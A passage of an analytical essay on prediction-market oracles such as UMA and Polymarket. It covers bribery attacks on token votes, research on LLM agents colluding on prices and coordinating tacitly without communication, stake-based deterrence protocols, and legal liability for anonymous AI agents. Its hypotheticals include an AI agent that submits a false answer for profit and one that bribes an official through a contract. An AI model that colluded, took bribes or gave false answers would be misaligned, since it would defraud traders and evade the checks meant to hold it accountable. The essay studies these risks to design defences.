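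Someone with three million UMA tokens would lose about $300,000 in the same crash and might well decide the vote, so an $8,000 fund wouldn't tempt them. UMA's concentrated ownership therefore gives some protection against outside bribes, though it also makes it easier for a few holders to collude.

### Replies to the bribe

The most direct remedy is to put more of each voter's money at risk. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc, who designed Truthcoin, with the idea of a penalty that grows with disagreement until the minority in a nearly even vote loses its whole deposit. The bribe would then have to exceed the deposit. With UMA's stake, the attacker would need to back promises of more than $5 million instead of $8,000. But honest voters in an ambiguous market could lose their whole deposits for reading the rules differently from the majority.

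Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who earns rewards for the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too, or voters who backed the false side could expect a future majority to punish them. But the attacker can pay to corrupt a single distant round. Voters who expect that round to reward the false side will then support that side in earlier rounds.

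Voters could instead try to exploit the attacker. If 51% vote No and 49% vote Yes, No wins and the Yes voters collect the bribe. But any voter promised more for Yes than for No has a reason to switch, and Yes wins if a few do. Buterin expected someone might eventually find a stable version of this strategy, but warned against counting on it.

An attacker's opponents can also bribe voters to report the truth. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that an attacker's gain is usually someone else's loss, which is always true in a prediction market. If No holders promise a larger bribe, the attacker must raise the original offer or risk having to pay it. Only the losing side pays, and in a simple majority vote it may owe money to almost half the voters. An attacker who doesn't know how much money the opponents have would be taking a large risk.

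The post suggests that each voter would choose the side with the higher bribe, H, with probability H/(H + L), where L is the lower bribe. That can't be quite right for a large group. If H is $30 and L is $10, each voter would choose the $30 side 75% of the time, and it would almost always win. Voters would then do better by switching to the other side and collecting its bribe. The formula makes more sense as the probability that the side with the higher bribe wins, which requires individual voters to be split much more evenly.

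A bidding war also needs someone to fund the honest side. If a false ruling would cost 2,000 people $50 each, none of them has much reason to offer thousands of dollars in bribes, and each would rather someone else did.

The last reply is that people often don't behave like the voters in the table. Some won't lie for $8, and others will never hear of the offer. Buterin noted that the same attack should work on bitcoin's mining system, which had survived anyway. It may have survived because attackers can't be sure enough people will take the money.

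### What changes when the voters are programs

That protection is weaker when the voters are AI agents. A person may reasonably ignore an $8 bribe that takes an hour to understand, but an agent can search for bribe contracts, read the code and simulate the payout for a few cents. An agent instructed only to maximise the return on its owner's tokens has a reason to accept. The owner can tell it never to take bribes, but other voters cannot confirm that the owner has done so.

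Agents can also use smart contracts to bind one another to a voting agreement. Members of a human voting group may back out at the last moment, but a contract can hold a deposit from each member and confiscate it if the revealed vote differs from the agreed one. Honest voters could use contracts too. A contract could collect $5 from each of the 2,000 traders in the earlier example and return the money unless the total reached $10,000, so nobody would have to fund a counter-bribe alone.

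Running many wallets gives an operator no extra power in a UMA vote. A million tokens carry a million votes whether they are in one wallet or a thousand. Splitting them only hides the owner, which could make one person's opinion look like a consensus.

Controlling many wallets matters much more in a system that counts identities. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain system in which agents from different owners make rules and share work, with one vote per agent. In the prototype, an agent must lock up about $2.50 to register, so fifty fake participants would tie up only about $125, which the operator could get back later. The proposed stake for real use is 10% of a project's value, so ten identities would require stakes equal to the project's full value.

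A limit on how much each participant can stake has the same weakness. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a language model as judge, with traders staking money to challenge its decisions. It recommends capping stakes so that wealthy traders can't dominate disputes. If the cap is $1,000 per wallet, someone with $50,000 can stake it all by using 50 wallets.

Round-the-clock monitoring helps both attackers and honest voters. An attacker's program can wait for a quiet weekend, like the one allegedly chosen for the mineral deal proposal. Honest voters can run programs that vote at any hour, so such timing is less useful and fewer votes fall short of the 65% threshold.

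The hardest problem to detect may be identical voting without any agreement between voters. If many owners use the same model to decide their votes, the copies are likely to give the same answer to the same evidence. UMA's commit-reveal system, described in a June 2025 post subtitled "How UMA's Commit-Reveal Prevents Collusion", hides voters' choices from one another but doesn't stop copies of a model from reaching the same answer independently. If those copies control more than 35% of the stake, a single misreading can block the correct answer.

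### Can models agree without communicating?

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agreement in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* by giving more than 20 models questions with several acceptable answers and no way to communicate. The questions came from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions were to just pick an answer, to guess what a partner would pick, and to try to match the partner. Each model answered each of the 28 questions 90 times, with the options in three orders.

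The researchers measured the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If m out of n participants choose an option, that option adds m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) to this chance. For example, if eight out of ten choose one option and two choose another, the chance is 58/90, or 64%.

When told only to pick an option, the models agreed more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best choice often depended on shared culture. Prompting them to pick the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above.

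Two other results are relevant to token votes. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

The experiment shows that sealed choices and separate conversations don't make models' answers independent. It doesn't show that models would coordinate on a falsehood, because its questions, unlike most UMA disputes, had no true answer, and most of the models in the main comparison date from 2024 or 2025. On a question as unclear as the Arden one, a habit as trivial as choosing the first option could move many votes in the same direction.

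### Collusion in simulated markets

Most experiments on collusion between models have them set prices for competing firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a design, first used with GPT-4, in which each model sets one firm's price for 300 rounds. Each model sees the last 100 rounds and its own notes, but can't send messages. The usual benchmark is the competitive price, at which no firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. If prices stay well above it, the models may have learned not to undercut each other.

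*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how collusion depends on the number and type of agents. Patient agents give more weight to future profits than short-sighted agents, which mostly seek immediate profit.

| Agents setting prices | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
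| One patient and one short-sighted agent | about 10% |

Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program prevented lasting cooperation. However, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level in a market where five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The number of agents alone therefore doesn't determine whether they collude.

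The owner's instructions also matter. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly revised the agents' prompts to increase profit. The revised prompts made collusion more stable without anyone having to ask for it, and the collusion carried over to markets with different demand.

The most recent test, *Sticky Collusion* (2026), used a much newer model, GPT-6-Luna. Two firms competed in five separate markets for 30 rounds, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. The researchers counted collusion once both firms had priced between about $1.70 and $2.32 in two rounds. This happened in three markets, after 13, 21 and 23 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price, which is the price that would maximize the firms' joint profit.

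The researchers also ran an auction with five buyers and five sellers, in which the sellers could chat and were under pressure to raise their margins. Only one session ended up at a price well above the competitive $90, at $97.13. The others ranged from $86.68 to $90.50.

These results only partly carry over to token votes. A firm in a price cartel can earn more by undercutting the others, which is one reason cartels become fragile as they grow. A UMA voter who votes against the majority loses money, so a voting bloc should be easier to hold together than a cartel of the same size. But the bloc is harder to form, because it needs 65% of the stake and most voters initially expect the true answer to win.

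There is less evidence on strategic voting itself. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 600 small elections. In half of them, a voter can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. A program that submits random valid ballots finds such a misreport in 22% of those cases, a baseline for judging models, but the paper doesn't include results for any language model. The test also shows the model everyone else's ballot, which UMA's sealed vote would hide, and leaves out bets and bribes, the main reasons a UMA voter would lie.

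No coordinated attack by AI voters on a live oracle appears to have been documented. The evidence about machines comes from games and simulations.

### Matching the stake to the market

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that would make voters risk at least as much as they could gain. When someone challenges an answer, the protocol estimates the possible gain, π, from the market's open interest. The vote can go ahead only if voters commit at least π/α, where α is the share of the committed stake needed to control the vote. A market with $2 million in open interest and a 65% threshold would need about $3.1 million in committed stake, so anyone who forces a false answer would have to put at least $2 million at risk.

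A second condition covers stakes that back several markets. The protocol divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their commitments, and no voter's total across all markets can exceed that voter's stake. For example, a voter with $1 million staked could be the sole backer of one market that requires $600,000, but not of two such markets at once, so one of them would have to wait.

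The proof assigns the gain from each false ruling to the voters who supported it, in proportion to the stake they used. The two conditions guarantee that no voter's share of the gain is larger than what that voter would lose, so the group's total gain is no larger than its total loss, however many markets it attacks.

Deterrence depends on the protocol actually taking the stake. Traders receive their payout as soon as the vote is decided, but the winning voters' tokens stay locked for a review period, which the simulation sets at 48 hours. Anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted second-tier authority. If the authority finds that the vote was clearly wrong, the payout stands, but the protocol slashes the responsible voters' tokens and compensates the traders.

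This would also mean that the P + epsilon bribe is no longer free. Under UMA's rules, a bribed voter keeps their stake if the false answer wins. Under the new protocol, that voter would lose it on review, so the attacker would have to pay bribes even after a successful attack. Those bribes would have to cover lost stake worth at least as much as the attack could gain.

### Paying voters to take part

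Voters won't risk large stakes for nothing, so the protocol offers a fixed reward for each market and divides it among them by stake. A voter joins if their share covers the cost of checking the evidence. Suppose checking costs $1 and the market requires $3.1 million in total stake. A voter staking $500,000 breaks even when the total reward is about $6.20, while a voter staking $10,000 breaks even at $310. Attracting a few large voters is therefore much cheaper than attracting many small ones.

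Liu and colleagues simulated the rewards needed for historical markets, excluding the 24 that were too large for UMA's stake.

| Average cost of checking a market | Reward sufficient for 99% of markets |
| --- | --- |
| $0.20, with help from AI | about $20 |
| $1, about five minutes of a person's time | about $120 |
| $4, about 20 minutes of a person's time | about $480 |

The costs are assumptions, since voting records don't show how much work voters did. The simulation handles each market separately, and often only one or a few large voters take part, which keeps rewards low but leaves the decision to very few people. Finding exactly which voters will take part is computationally hard, even for one market, so the researchers use methods that guarantee enough stake but don't always find the lowest reward. For several markets at once, their method relies on a group of large voters with enough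 stake to back every market, and pays enough to keep every member involved.

The security proof covers any group of voters, human or machine, including one operator with a thousand wallets or a set of agents bound together by code. But machine voters make the proof's assumptions less likely to hold.

One assumption is that every participant checks the evidence and learns the correct answer. Copies of a model might all accept the same forged notice as genuine, and no penalty can deter a voter that doesn't know its answer is false. The penalty would still give owners a reason to improve their agents, because owners would lose money for being wrong rather than for disagreeing with the majority. But the second-tier authority would need to reach its own judgement, because if it relied on the same model as the voters, it might accept the same forged notice.

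The protocol also assumes that someone appeals every manipulated ruling and that the authority always slashes the right voters. It doesn't apply to ambiguous markets such as the Zelensky suit question. And if the stake is in a token like UMA, an attacker can recover part of the penalty by selling the token short. An attacker who loses $2 million in tokens but has sold short the same amount makes back $1 million if the price halves. A protocol could avoid this by requiring stakes in tokens pegged to the dollar.

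### AgentCity's deterrence condition

Ruan and Zhang allow for reviewers missing some cheating. In AgentCity, several agents check a piece of work, and the system accepts it if a majority approves. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the possible profit. The expected penalty is the stake times the chance of detection times the fraction of the stake that the system slashes.

The main example has three checkers, each with a 12% chance of being willing to collude. Each honest checker notices a subtle manipulation half the time, so the chance of detection depends on how many collude.

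| Colluding checkers | Chance of this number | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68.1% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0 |

The average chance of detection is 80.5%. If the system slashes 33% of a cheater's stake, the stake must be about 3.76 times the possible profit to deter cheating, or $376,000 for a $100,000 project. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling that stake for safety. The prototype's stakes would deter only cheating worth less than about 10 cents.

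If the honest checkers all notice or miss the same things, the average chance of detection falls to 48% and the required stake rises to about $631,000. With five independent checkers instead of three, detection rises to 93% and the stake falls to about $324,000. All these inputs are assumptions, not measurements.

The formula seems too optimistic because it counts a manipulation as detected if a single honest checker notices it, although the other two could outvote that checker and approve the work. If two of the three have to notice, the average chance of detection falls to about 41%, and the required stake nearly doubles to about 7.4 times the profit.

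Coordinated agents create a more basic problem, because the 80.5% is an average over cases in which the attacker controls none, one or more of the checkers. An operator who runs two of the three knows that the chance of detection is zero, so no stake is large enough to deter cheating. The condition works against agents that decide separately whether to collude, but one owner can get around it by waiting until two of their agents are checking the same job.

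### Random juries and limits on market size

Drawing jurors at random makes it harder for an attacker to wait for that opportunity. If an attacker controls 30% of the stake and jurors are drawn in proportion to stake, the attacker gets a majority of three jurors 22% of the time and a majority of 15 only 5% of the time. Appeals to larger juries can therefore correct a bad draw, but not a mistake that most potential jurors share.

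Random selection is also less useful against a public bribe, because the contract can promise the money to whoever is chosen. Appeals may help more. In a reply to the post on bidding wars, a researcher described a system in which jurors on the winning side share a fixed reward and each appeal leads to another vote. Some jurors then have a reason to force an appeal, hoping that the attacker will run out of money. If the attacker can't afford to bribe the next jury, the false answer eventually loses and the attacker owes the earlier bribes. An attacker with enough money to cover every round could still win.

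The simplest defence is to limit how much attackers can earn from a false ruling. Suppose an attack would cut the price of UMA by 30%, costing voters with 65% of the stake $2.9 million. Polymarket could then cap open interest at $2.9 million across all the markets decided in the same voting cycle, since attackers could target several at once. But that cap would rule out many of the markets people most want to trade.

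A cap works the same way against people and machines, but it depends on Polymarket being able to see everything an attacker stands to gain. The attacker might have bet on the UMA token itself or made a private agreement with another trader. The safe limit also falls whenever the token's price does, and by then traders may have already filled the market to the old limit.

Liu and colleagues suggest sending any market too large for the available stake straight to the second-tier authority. That authority would then decide the largest markets directly, much as Kalshi does.

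## Who is responsible for an anonymous agent

An oracle's penalties can take only money that someone has locked up in advance. Courts can also take a person's other assets, and prosecutors can seek a prison sentence, but both need a defendant and a legal reason to hold that defendant responsible.

### A false answer that nobody disputes

Suppose the Arden authority never sold any tickets, so the tram never carried the public. At three in the morning on 1 July, an AI agent whose address is on the proposer whitelist answers Yes. Nobody disputes the answer within two hours, so the market pays the Yes holders. Traders who had bought 100,000 No shares at an average of 60 cents lose $60,000. The agent gets its $750 bond back, plus a $5 reward.

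A second anonymous wallet had bought 20,000 Yes shares at 3 cents each just before the proposal, and it makes a profit of $19,400. One person may own both wallets and have told the agent to lie. Or the agent may have believed a forged notice, and the buyer may be the forger or a lucky stranger. The No holders lose the same amount in each case, but their legal position depends heavily on what happened.

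### The owner

AI agents aren't legal persons, so nobody can sue the program, and a court would probably treat it as its owner's tool. If the owner told the agent to lie and profited from the Yes shares, the traders could sue for fraud and prosecutors could bring charges. If the agent made a mistake, the traders would probably have to claim negligence, which US courts generally reject between strangers when the only harm is lost money. The owner could also argue that everyone who uses UMA's oracle knows some proposals are wrong and has agreed that the penalty for a wrong one is losing the bond.

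The traders also have to find the owner. A trail of transactions often leads to an exchange that knows its customer's name, and a court can order the exchange to disclose it. Marino and Juels note that people can avoid being identified this way by using exchanges with lax identity checks, or by sending the money through a mixer, a service that hides where crypto came from. Even a traceable owner may be fairly safe from private lawsuits, because someone who lost $3,000 is unlikely to pay a lawyer and a blockchain analyst to follow a trail that may end abroad.

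### What the manipulation cases have decided

Prosecutors can afford to search for the person behind an anonymous agent, but a prominent case of on-chain manipulation has gone badly for them so far. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took $110 million from Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts. He held contracts on Mango that tracked the price of its token, MNGO. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, which raised the price that Mango's oracle reported, and then borrowed against his paper profits.

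A jury convicted Eisenberg, but a federal judge in New York overturned the verdict in May 2025. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors hadn't linked the trading closely enough to New York and hadn't proved the false statement needed for wire fraud. The judge vacated the fraud and manipulation convictions and acquitted him of the third charge, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry the vacated charges (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* (2026) reports that prosecutors appealed, arguing that the decision "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud". There seems to have been no ruling on the appeal yet.

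The Arden owner could find it harder to win on the same point. The judge found no proof that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false, whereas the proposer here submitted a false answer to a question of fact. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the owner knew the answer was false, which is difficult if the agent chose it by itself.

Eisenberg also argued that his trades were lawful because the exchange's code permitted them. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that a platform's code can help define what its users may expect of one another, but that the court gave the code no weight when judging his trades outside that platform. A proposer might likewise argue that UMA's rules allow wrong answers at a price, but that wouldn't excuse forging a notice on a news site or moving the bitcoin price on Binance to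 win a bet on Polymarket.

Another prosecution involves a US Army sergeant who allegedly bet on Polymarket that the US would capture Nicolás Maduro. *Strange Judges* reports five felony charges and a profit of roughly $400,000 from bets based on classified intelligence. In August 2026, a judge let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, oppose the sergeant's request to dismiss the charges, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. The case shows that investigators can sometimes connect a Polymarket account to a named person, although it concerns secret information rather than false answers.

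Regulators' guidance on AI has mostly addressed firms they already supervise. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. That December, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that existing rules apply when they use AI. The anonymous owner of a wallet has no licence or supervisor, so this guidance is of little help to the Arden traders.

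### Developers, model companies and wallet providers

The companies that supply the agent's software, model and wallet are easier to find than its owner, and they probably have more money. But they can use their terms of service to shift responsibility to the user.

Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, also offers wallets for AI agents. Its *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) make users "solely responsible" for any agent that uses their credentials, even if it acts without specific instructions, and for any further agents it creates. Users are also bound by any agreement the agent accepts through the platform. The wallet's signing key consists of two shares, and a payment needs both, so Circle can't move the money alone, but it may delay or refuse an agent's requests.

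Circle also doesn't guarantee its spending limits. A limit may not work if the payment amount is unknown when the agent authorises it, and the user may get only an email after the money has gone. The *Terms of Service* for Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase, also make users responsible for all conduct signed with their private keys.

These terms divide losses between a company and its customer. The Arden traders never agreed to them, so the terms alone can't stop the traders from suing Circle. But supplying a wallet that worked as intended is a weak reason to hold Circle liable. The traders' case would be stronger if Circle had known the agent was submitting false answers and kept processing its requests. Circle may be more useful to them as a source of evidence, especially if it checked the owner's identity.

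A developer who publishes free code has little connection to a stranger's use of it, but one who runs the agent for customers, takes a share of their profits, or advertises it as a reliable proposer is more exposed to liability. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help traders whose shares became worthless.

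The model company is even further removed from the proposal. It supplied text, probably without knowing which market it was for, and the owner's software turned that into a proposal. If the owner had downloaded the model and run it privately, the company wouldn't have a record of the request.

*Building Responsible AI Agents*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, advises developers to give their agents audit logs, disclosure and ways to escalate problems. It presents these mainly as ways to get other platforms to accept the agents. The logs could also help a careful developer in court, but they could hurt one who ignored repeated warnings recorded in them.

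### Token holders and the Ooki DAO case

UMA's token holders played no part in the Arden payout because nobody disputed the answer, so they never voted on it. If they had voted for the false answer, the traders might have tried to hold them liable as a group. The CFTC took a similar approach against Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that runs a blockchain project through token votes).

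The CFTC first settled with bZeroX, the company behind the trading platform, then sued its successor, Ooki DAO, for the same violations. The agency treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people with a common purpose but no charter. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's theory that people joined the association by voting their tokens on how to run the project. The DAO had no office where anyone could deliver legal papers, so the judge let the CFTC deliver them through the project's help chat and online forum.

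Ooki DAO never responded to the CFTC's lawsuit, and the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading and registration bans. The judge also ordered the website shut down, and the order extended to the companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) quotes the CFTC's statement that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and can be liable for breaking the law. But Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that a default judgment has limited power as precedent. Ooki's members had a reason not to contest the case, since anyone who appeared in court for the DAO risked personal liability.

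The CFTC's theory fits some of what UMA's holders do. In August 2025 they approved the separate oracle for Polymarket, which was clearly a decision about how to run the project. Voting on a disputed fact, such as whether a tram has opened, is more like serving on a jury, and voters who have never spoken to one another may share no purpose beyond earning rewards.

Private plaintiffs have also tried to hold token holders liable. In Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, a 2023 case about an earlier version of the same project, users who had lost money in a theft argued that the token holders were general partners. A California federal court allowed the claim to proceed. Partners can be liable for one another's mistakes. If courts applied this theory to UMA, careful holders might stop voting and leave the decisions to people who are harder to find.

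### Suing Polymarket

Traders William Wood and Thomas Bush sued Polymarket on 3 July 2026 in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, in the only lawsuit so far over the Strategy bitcoin market. The case has index number 158389/2026, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). The defendants include Adventure One and Blockratize, which do business as Polymarket, along with Shayne Coplan and the chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber. The Defiant doesn't list UMA or its voters as defendants.

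The plaintiffs held Yes shares and claim that Polymarket broke its contract by changing the question after the sale. They also accuse it of breaching its duty of good faith, enriching itself unjustly, and violating New York's laws on deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the $1 that each of their shares would have paid, further damages and an injunction.

The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes the traders' argument that Polymarket's promise to resolve markets under pre-defined rules "is materially misleading" if it can add a confirmation deadline afterwards. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, highlights the allegation that Polymarket's process for finding the truth is open to manipulation. Polymarket hadn't replied publicly when The Defiant reported on the suit, and no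 court seems to have ruled since.

Polymarket can point to the disclaimer in its terms and to the token vote that produced the No ruling. It adopted UMA's oracle in 2022, the year it settled the CFTC's charge that it had run an unregistered market. Chepkova writes that handing disputes to outside token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. She also quotes the investor Nic Carter, who thinks Polymarket itself should be responsible for resolving disputes.

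Polymarket published no clarification, so the Arden traders couldn't accuse it of changing the rules. But Polymarket couldn't blame a token vote, because the market paid out only after an account with a special role had settled the answer. Polymarket's administrators also had the power to enter a different result. That power doesn't automatically create a legal duty to use it, but it weakens the argument that the company was only a bystander.

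Sports bettors, for comparison, can pick the right result and still lose in court. In September 2026, an Indiana federal judge threw out a lawsuit by 99 bettors after DraftKings cancelled their winning bets on a basketball game, according to Law360's *DraftKings Beats Class Action Over Voided NBA Game Bets*.

Companies may also try to keep such claims out of court. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit* that a US judge refused on 25 November to send claims about sports event contracts to private arbitration, because Robinhood's arbitration clause didn't cover them. The judge hasn't yet decided the claims themselves. Circle's terms require individual arbitration, which would stop its customers from combining small claims.

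Traders must also work out which company to sue, and where. A settlement agreement filed with Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal (2025) attributes Polymarket's activities before January 2022 to Blockratize and later ones to Adventure One. Since late 2025, Polymarket has also run a separate, CFTC-regulated exchange for Americans (ABC News, *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, 2026). Americans may not use the offshore platform, though many have done so anyway. An American who lost money on the Arden market could therefore face the objection that they shouldn't have been trading there.

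### What can stand in for a name

Developers have proposed several technical substitutes for identifying an agent's owner. Each establishes something useful, but an operator with many wallets can partly get around all of them.

| Substitute | What it proves | How many wallets help an operator avoid it | Cost in privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bond | Someone has money at risk | One wallet posts the bond while another collects the profit | Very little |
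| Identity and reputation registry | The same account did the earlier work | The wallets praise one another, or the operator drops a bad name | Anyone can study the agent's history |
| Proof of a human | The agent acts for a real, distinct person | The operator rents other people's credentials | The issuer may hold a face or iris scan |
| Signed log | Nobody has altered the record since signing | The operator shows only the honest agent's log | The log may expose strategies and instructions |
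| Spending limit | The wallet can't spend more than a set amount | The operator divides the money among wallets | Very little |
| Power to halt | Someone can stop this agent | The operator starts another copy | People learn whom to pressure |

A bond can penalize an anonymous agent because the contract already holds the money. Suppose one owner controls both the Arden proposer and the wallet with the Yes shares. If the lie succeeds, the owner makes $19,400. If someone disputes it and wins, the owner loses the $750 bond and the $600 spent on shares. The scheme loses money on average only if the chance of a successful dispute is above 93.5%. Without the bond, the threshold would be 97%, so the bond adds little deterrence.

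The oracle could keep bonds locked for 30 days to punish false answers discovered later. But this rule would favour a few wealthy proposers. With bonds of $750 each, a proposer that handles 4,247 questions a week, as one bot did in August, would need about $13.7 million.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, is meant to make a good track record valuable. It defines three registries, none of which requires the owner's legal name. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry collects feedback from the agent's customers. The validation registry stores the results of outside checks, such as rerunning the agent's work or examining a certificate from secure hardware.

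An owner can fake the feedback cheaply. Fifty of their own wallets could each pay the agent $1 for a task and leave a good review, and the owner would lose only the transaction fees. Even a genuine record may be worth less than one lie. A proposer that makes 100 proposals a month and earns an average of $2.74 on each would give up about $3,300 a year by losing its place on UMA's whitelist. The Arden lie is worth $19,400, and a new address needs only five good proposals to qualify for the list.

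Requiring proof that each identity belongs to a different human makes it harder to create many identities. A service such as World scans a person's iris, checks that the person hasn't enrolled before, and issues a credential. An agent can then prove that it acts for one of the enrolled people without revealing which one. This could help a voting system that gives each person one vote, but the Arden traders still wouldn't know whom to sue unless somebody could connect the credential to a name.

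Marino and Juels suggest a narrower use, in which crypto platforms ask for biometric approval only when a transaction looks unusual. They add that researchers should study how an agent might deceive a person into approving such a transaction.

In a signed log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can secretly rewrite an old entry. The policy record Algithami proposes could be part of such a log. An honest owner could also use a log to show that the Arden agent relied on a forged notice, but a dishonest owner could forge the notice, let the agent find it, and produce an identical log.

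Only a spending limit below $750 would have prevented the Arden losses. Halting the agent wouldn't have withdrawn its answer. An owner who noticed the mistake within two hours would have had to dispute the answer from another wallet, at a cost of $500.

Anyone who can halt an agent is an obvious defendant, so developers who fear liability may prefer to release agents that nobody can stop. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the decision to give up control as careless in itself.

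### Why anonymity could make agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives AI agents three new ways to cause harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that others may be unable to stop or undo an agent's transactions. Anonymity hides which agent is responsible. If investigators can't distinguish agents' wallets from people's, they also can't tell how much harm agents cause overall or how strict the rules should be.

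Because a smart contract pays automatically, it can guarantee payment to people who would never trust an anonymous stranger. In one scenario, an agent bets on politicians' deaths and then offers a bounty through a contract. In the Arden market, an agent might use a contract to offer a transport official money for posting a false notice, and the official might not know that the briber was a program.

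They recommend testing agents for these abilities before release, even agents that have no wallet, since an agent might write its own tools for using a blockchain. They also want researchers to study reversible transactions, off switches for contracts, and ways to recognise agents from their transactions. They warn that the blockchain community is unlikely to accept these controls unless they apply narrowly to agents.

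They consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale, make mistakes, and pursue aims that nobody gave them. This is only partly convincing for prediction markets. A person with a simple script could have submitted the false Arden answer. People also knew which agent was involved in the three real incidents that open their paper, including the mistaken $450,000 tip.

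Their argument is strongest for harm that nobody intended. Fraud law depends on what a person knew, and an owner who gave an agent a vague instruction to make money may have known nothing about the Arden market.

### The case for anonymous participation

People who have no passport, or whose banks won't deal with crypto, can still post a bond. Open access also benefits other traders, because every additional disputer may catch a false answer. The Arden market failed because nobody objected in time. If disputers had to give their names, there would probably be fewer of them, and honest people would be more likely to drop out than criminals with false papers.

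Anonymity can also protect people who report unwelcome facts. A proposer or voter living in Venezuela might have been afraid to contradict the government about the 2024 election under their own name. In any large market, losing traders might threaten a voter whose home address they know. If the voter is an AI agent, someone can threaten its owner instead and demand a different answer.

A bond can also penalize a false answer much faster than a court can. For a small loss, a quick and certain penalty is worth more than the right to bring an expensive lawsuit. When someone disputes a false answer, its proposer can lose $750 within a week, whatever country they live in. Wood and Bush had apparently received no ruling five months after they sued.

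These arguments are weaker for large token holders, because a ban on voting with a conflict of interest would be hard to enforce if their wallets are anonymous. Unlike anonymous disputers, who can't settle a market by themselves, a few large voters may decide who receives millions of dollars.

The rules could therefore differ by role. Disputers could remain anonymous, while the largest voters and the proposers in the largest markets would give their names to an independent organisation that disclosed them only under a court order. Those people would have to trust the organisation to resist hackers and governments. The organisation would also have to check that the named person controlled the wallet and wasn't acting for someone else. The Arden market would probably be too small for the naming rule to apply, so its traders would still depend on somebody disputing the answer at three in the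 morning.
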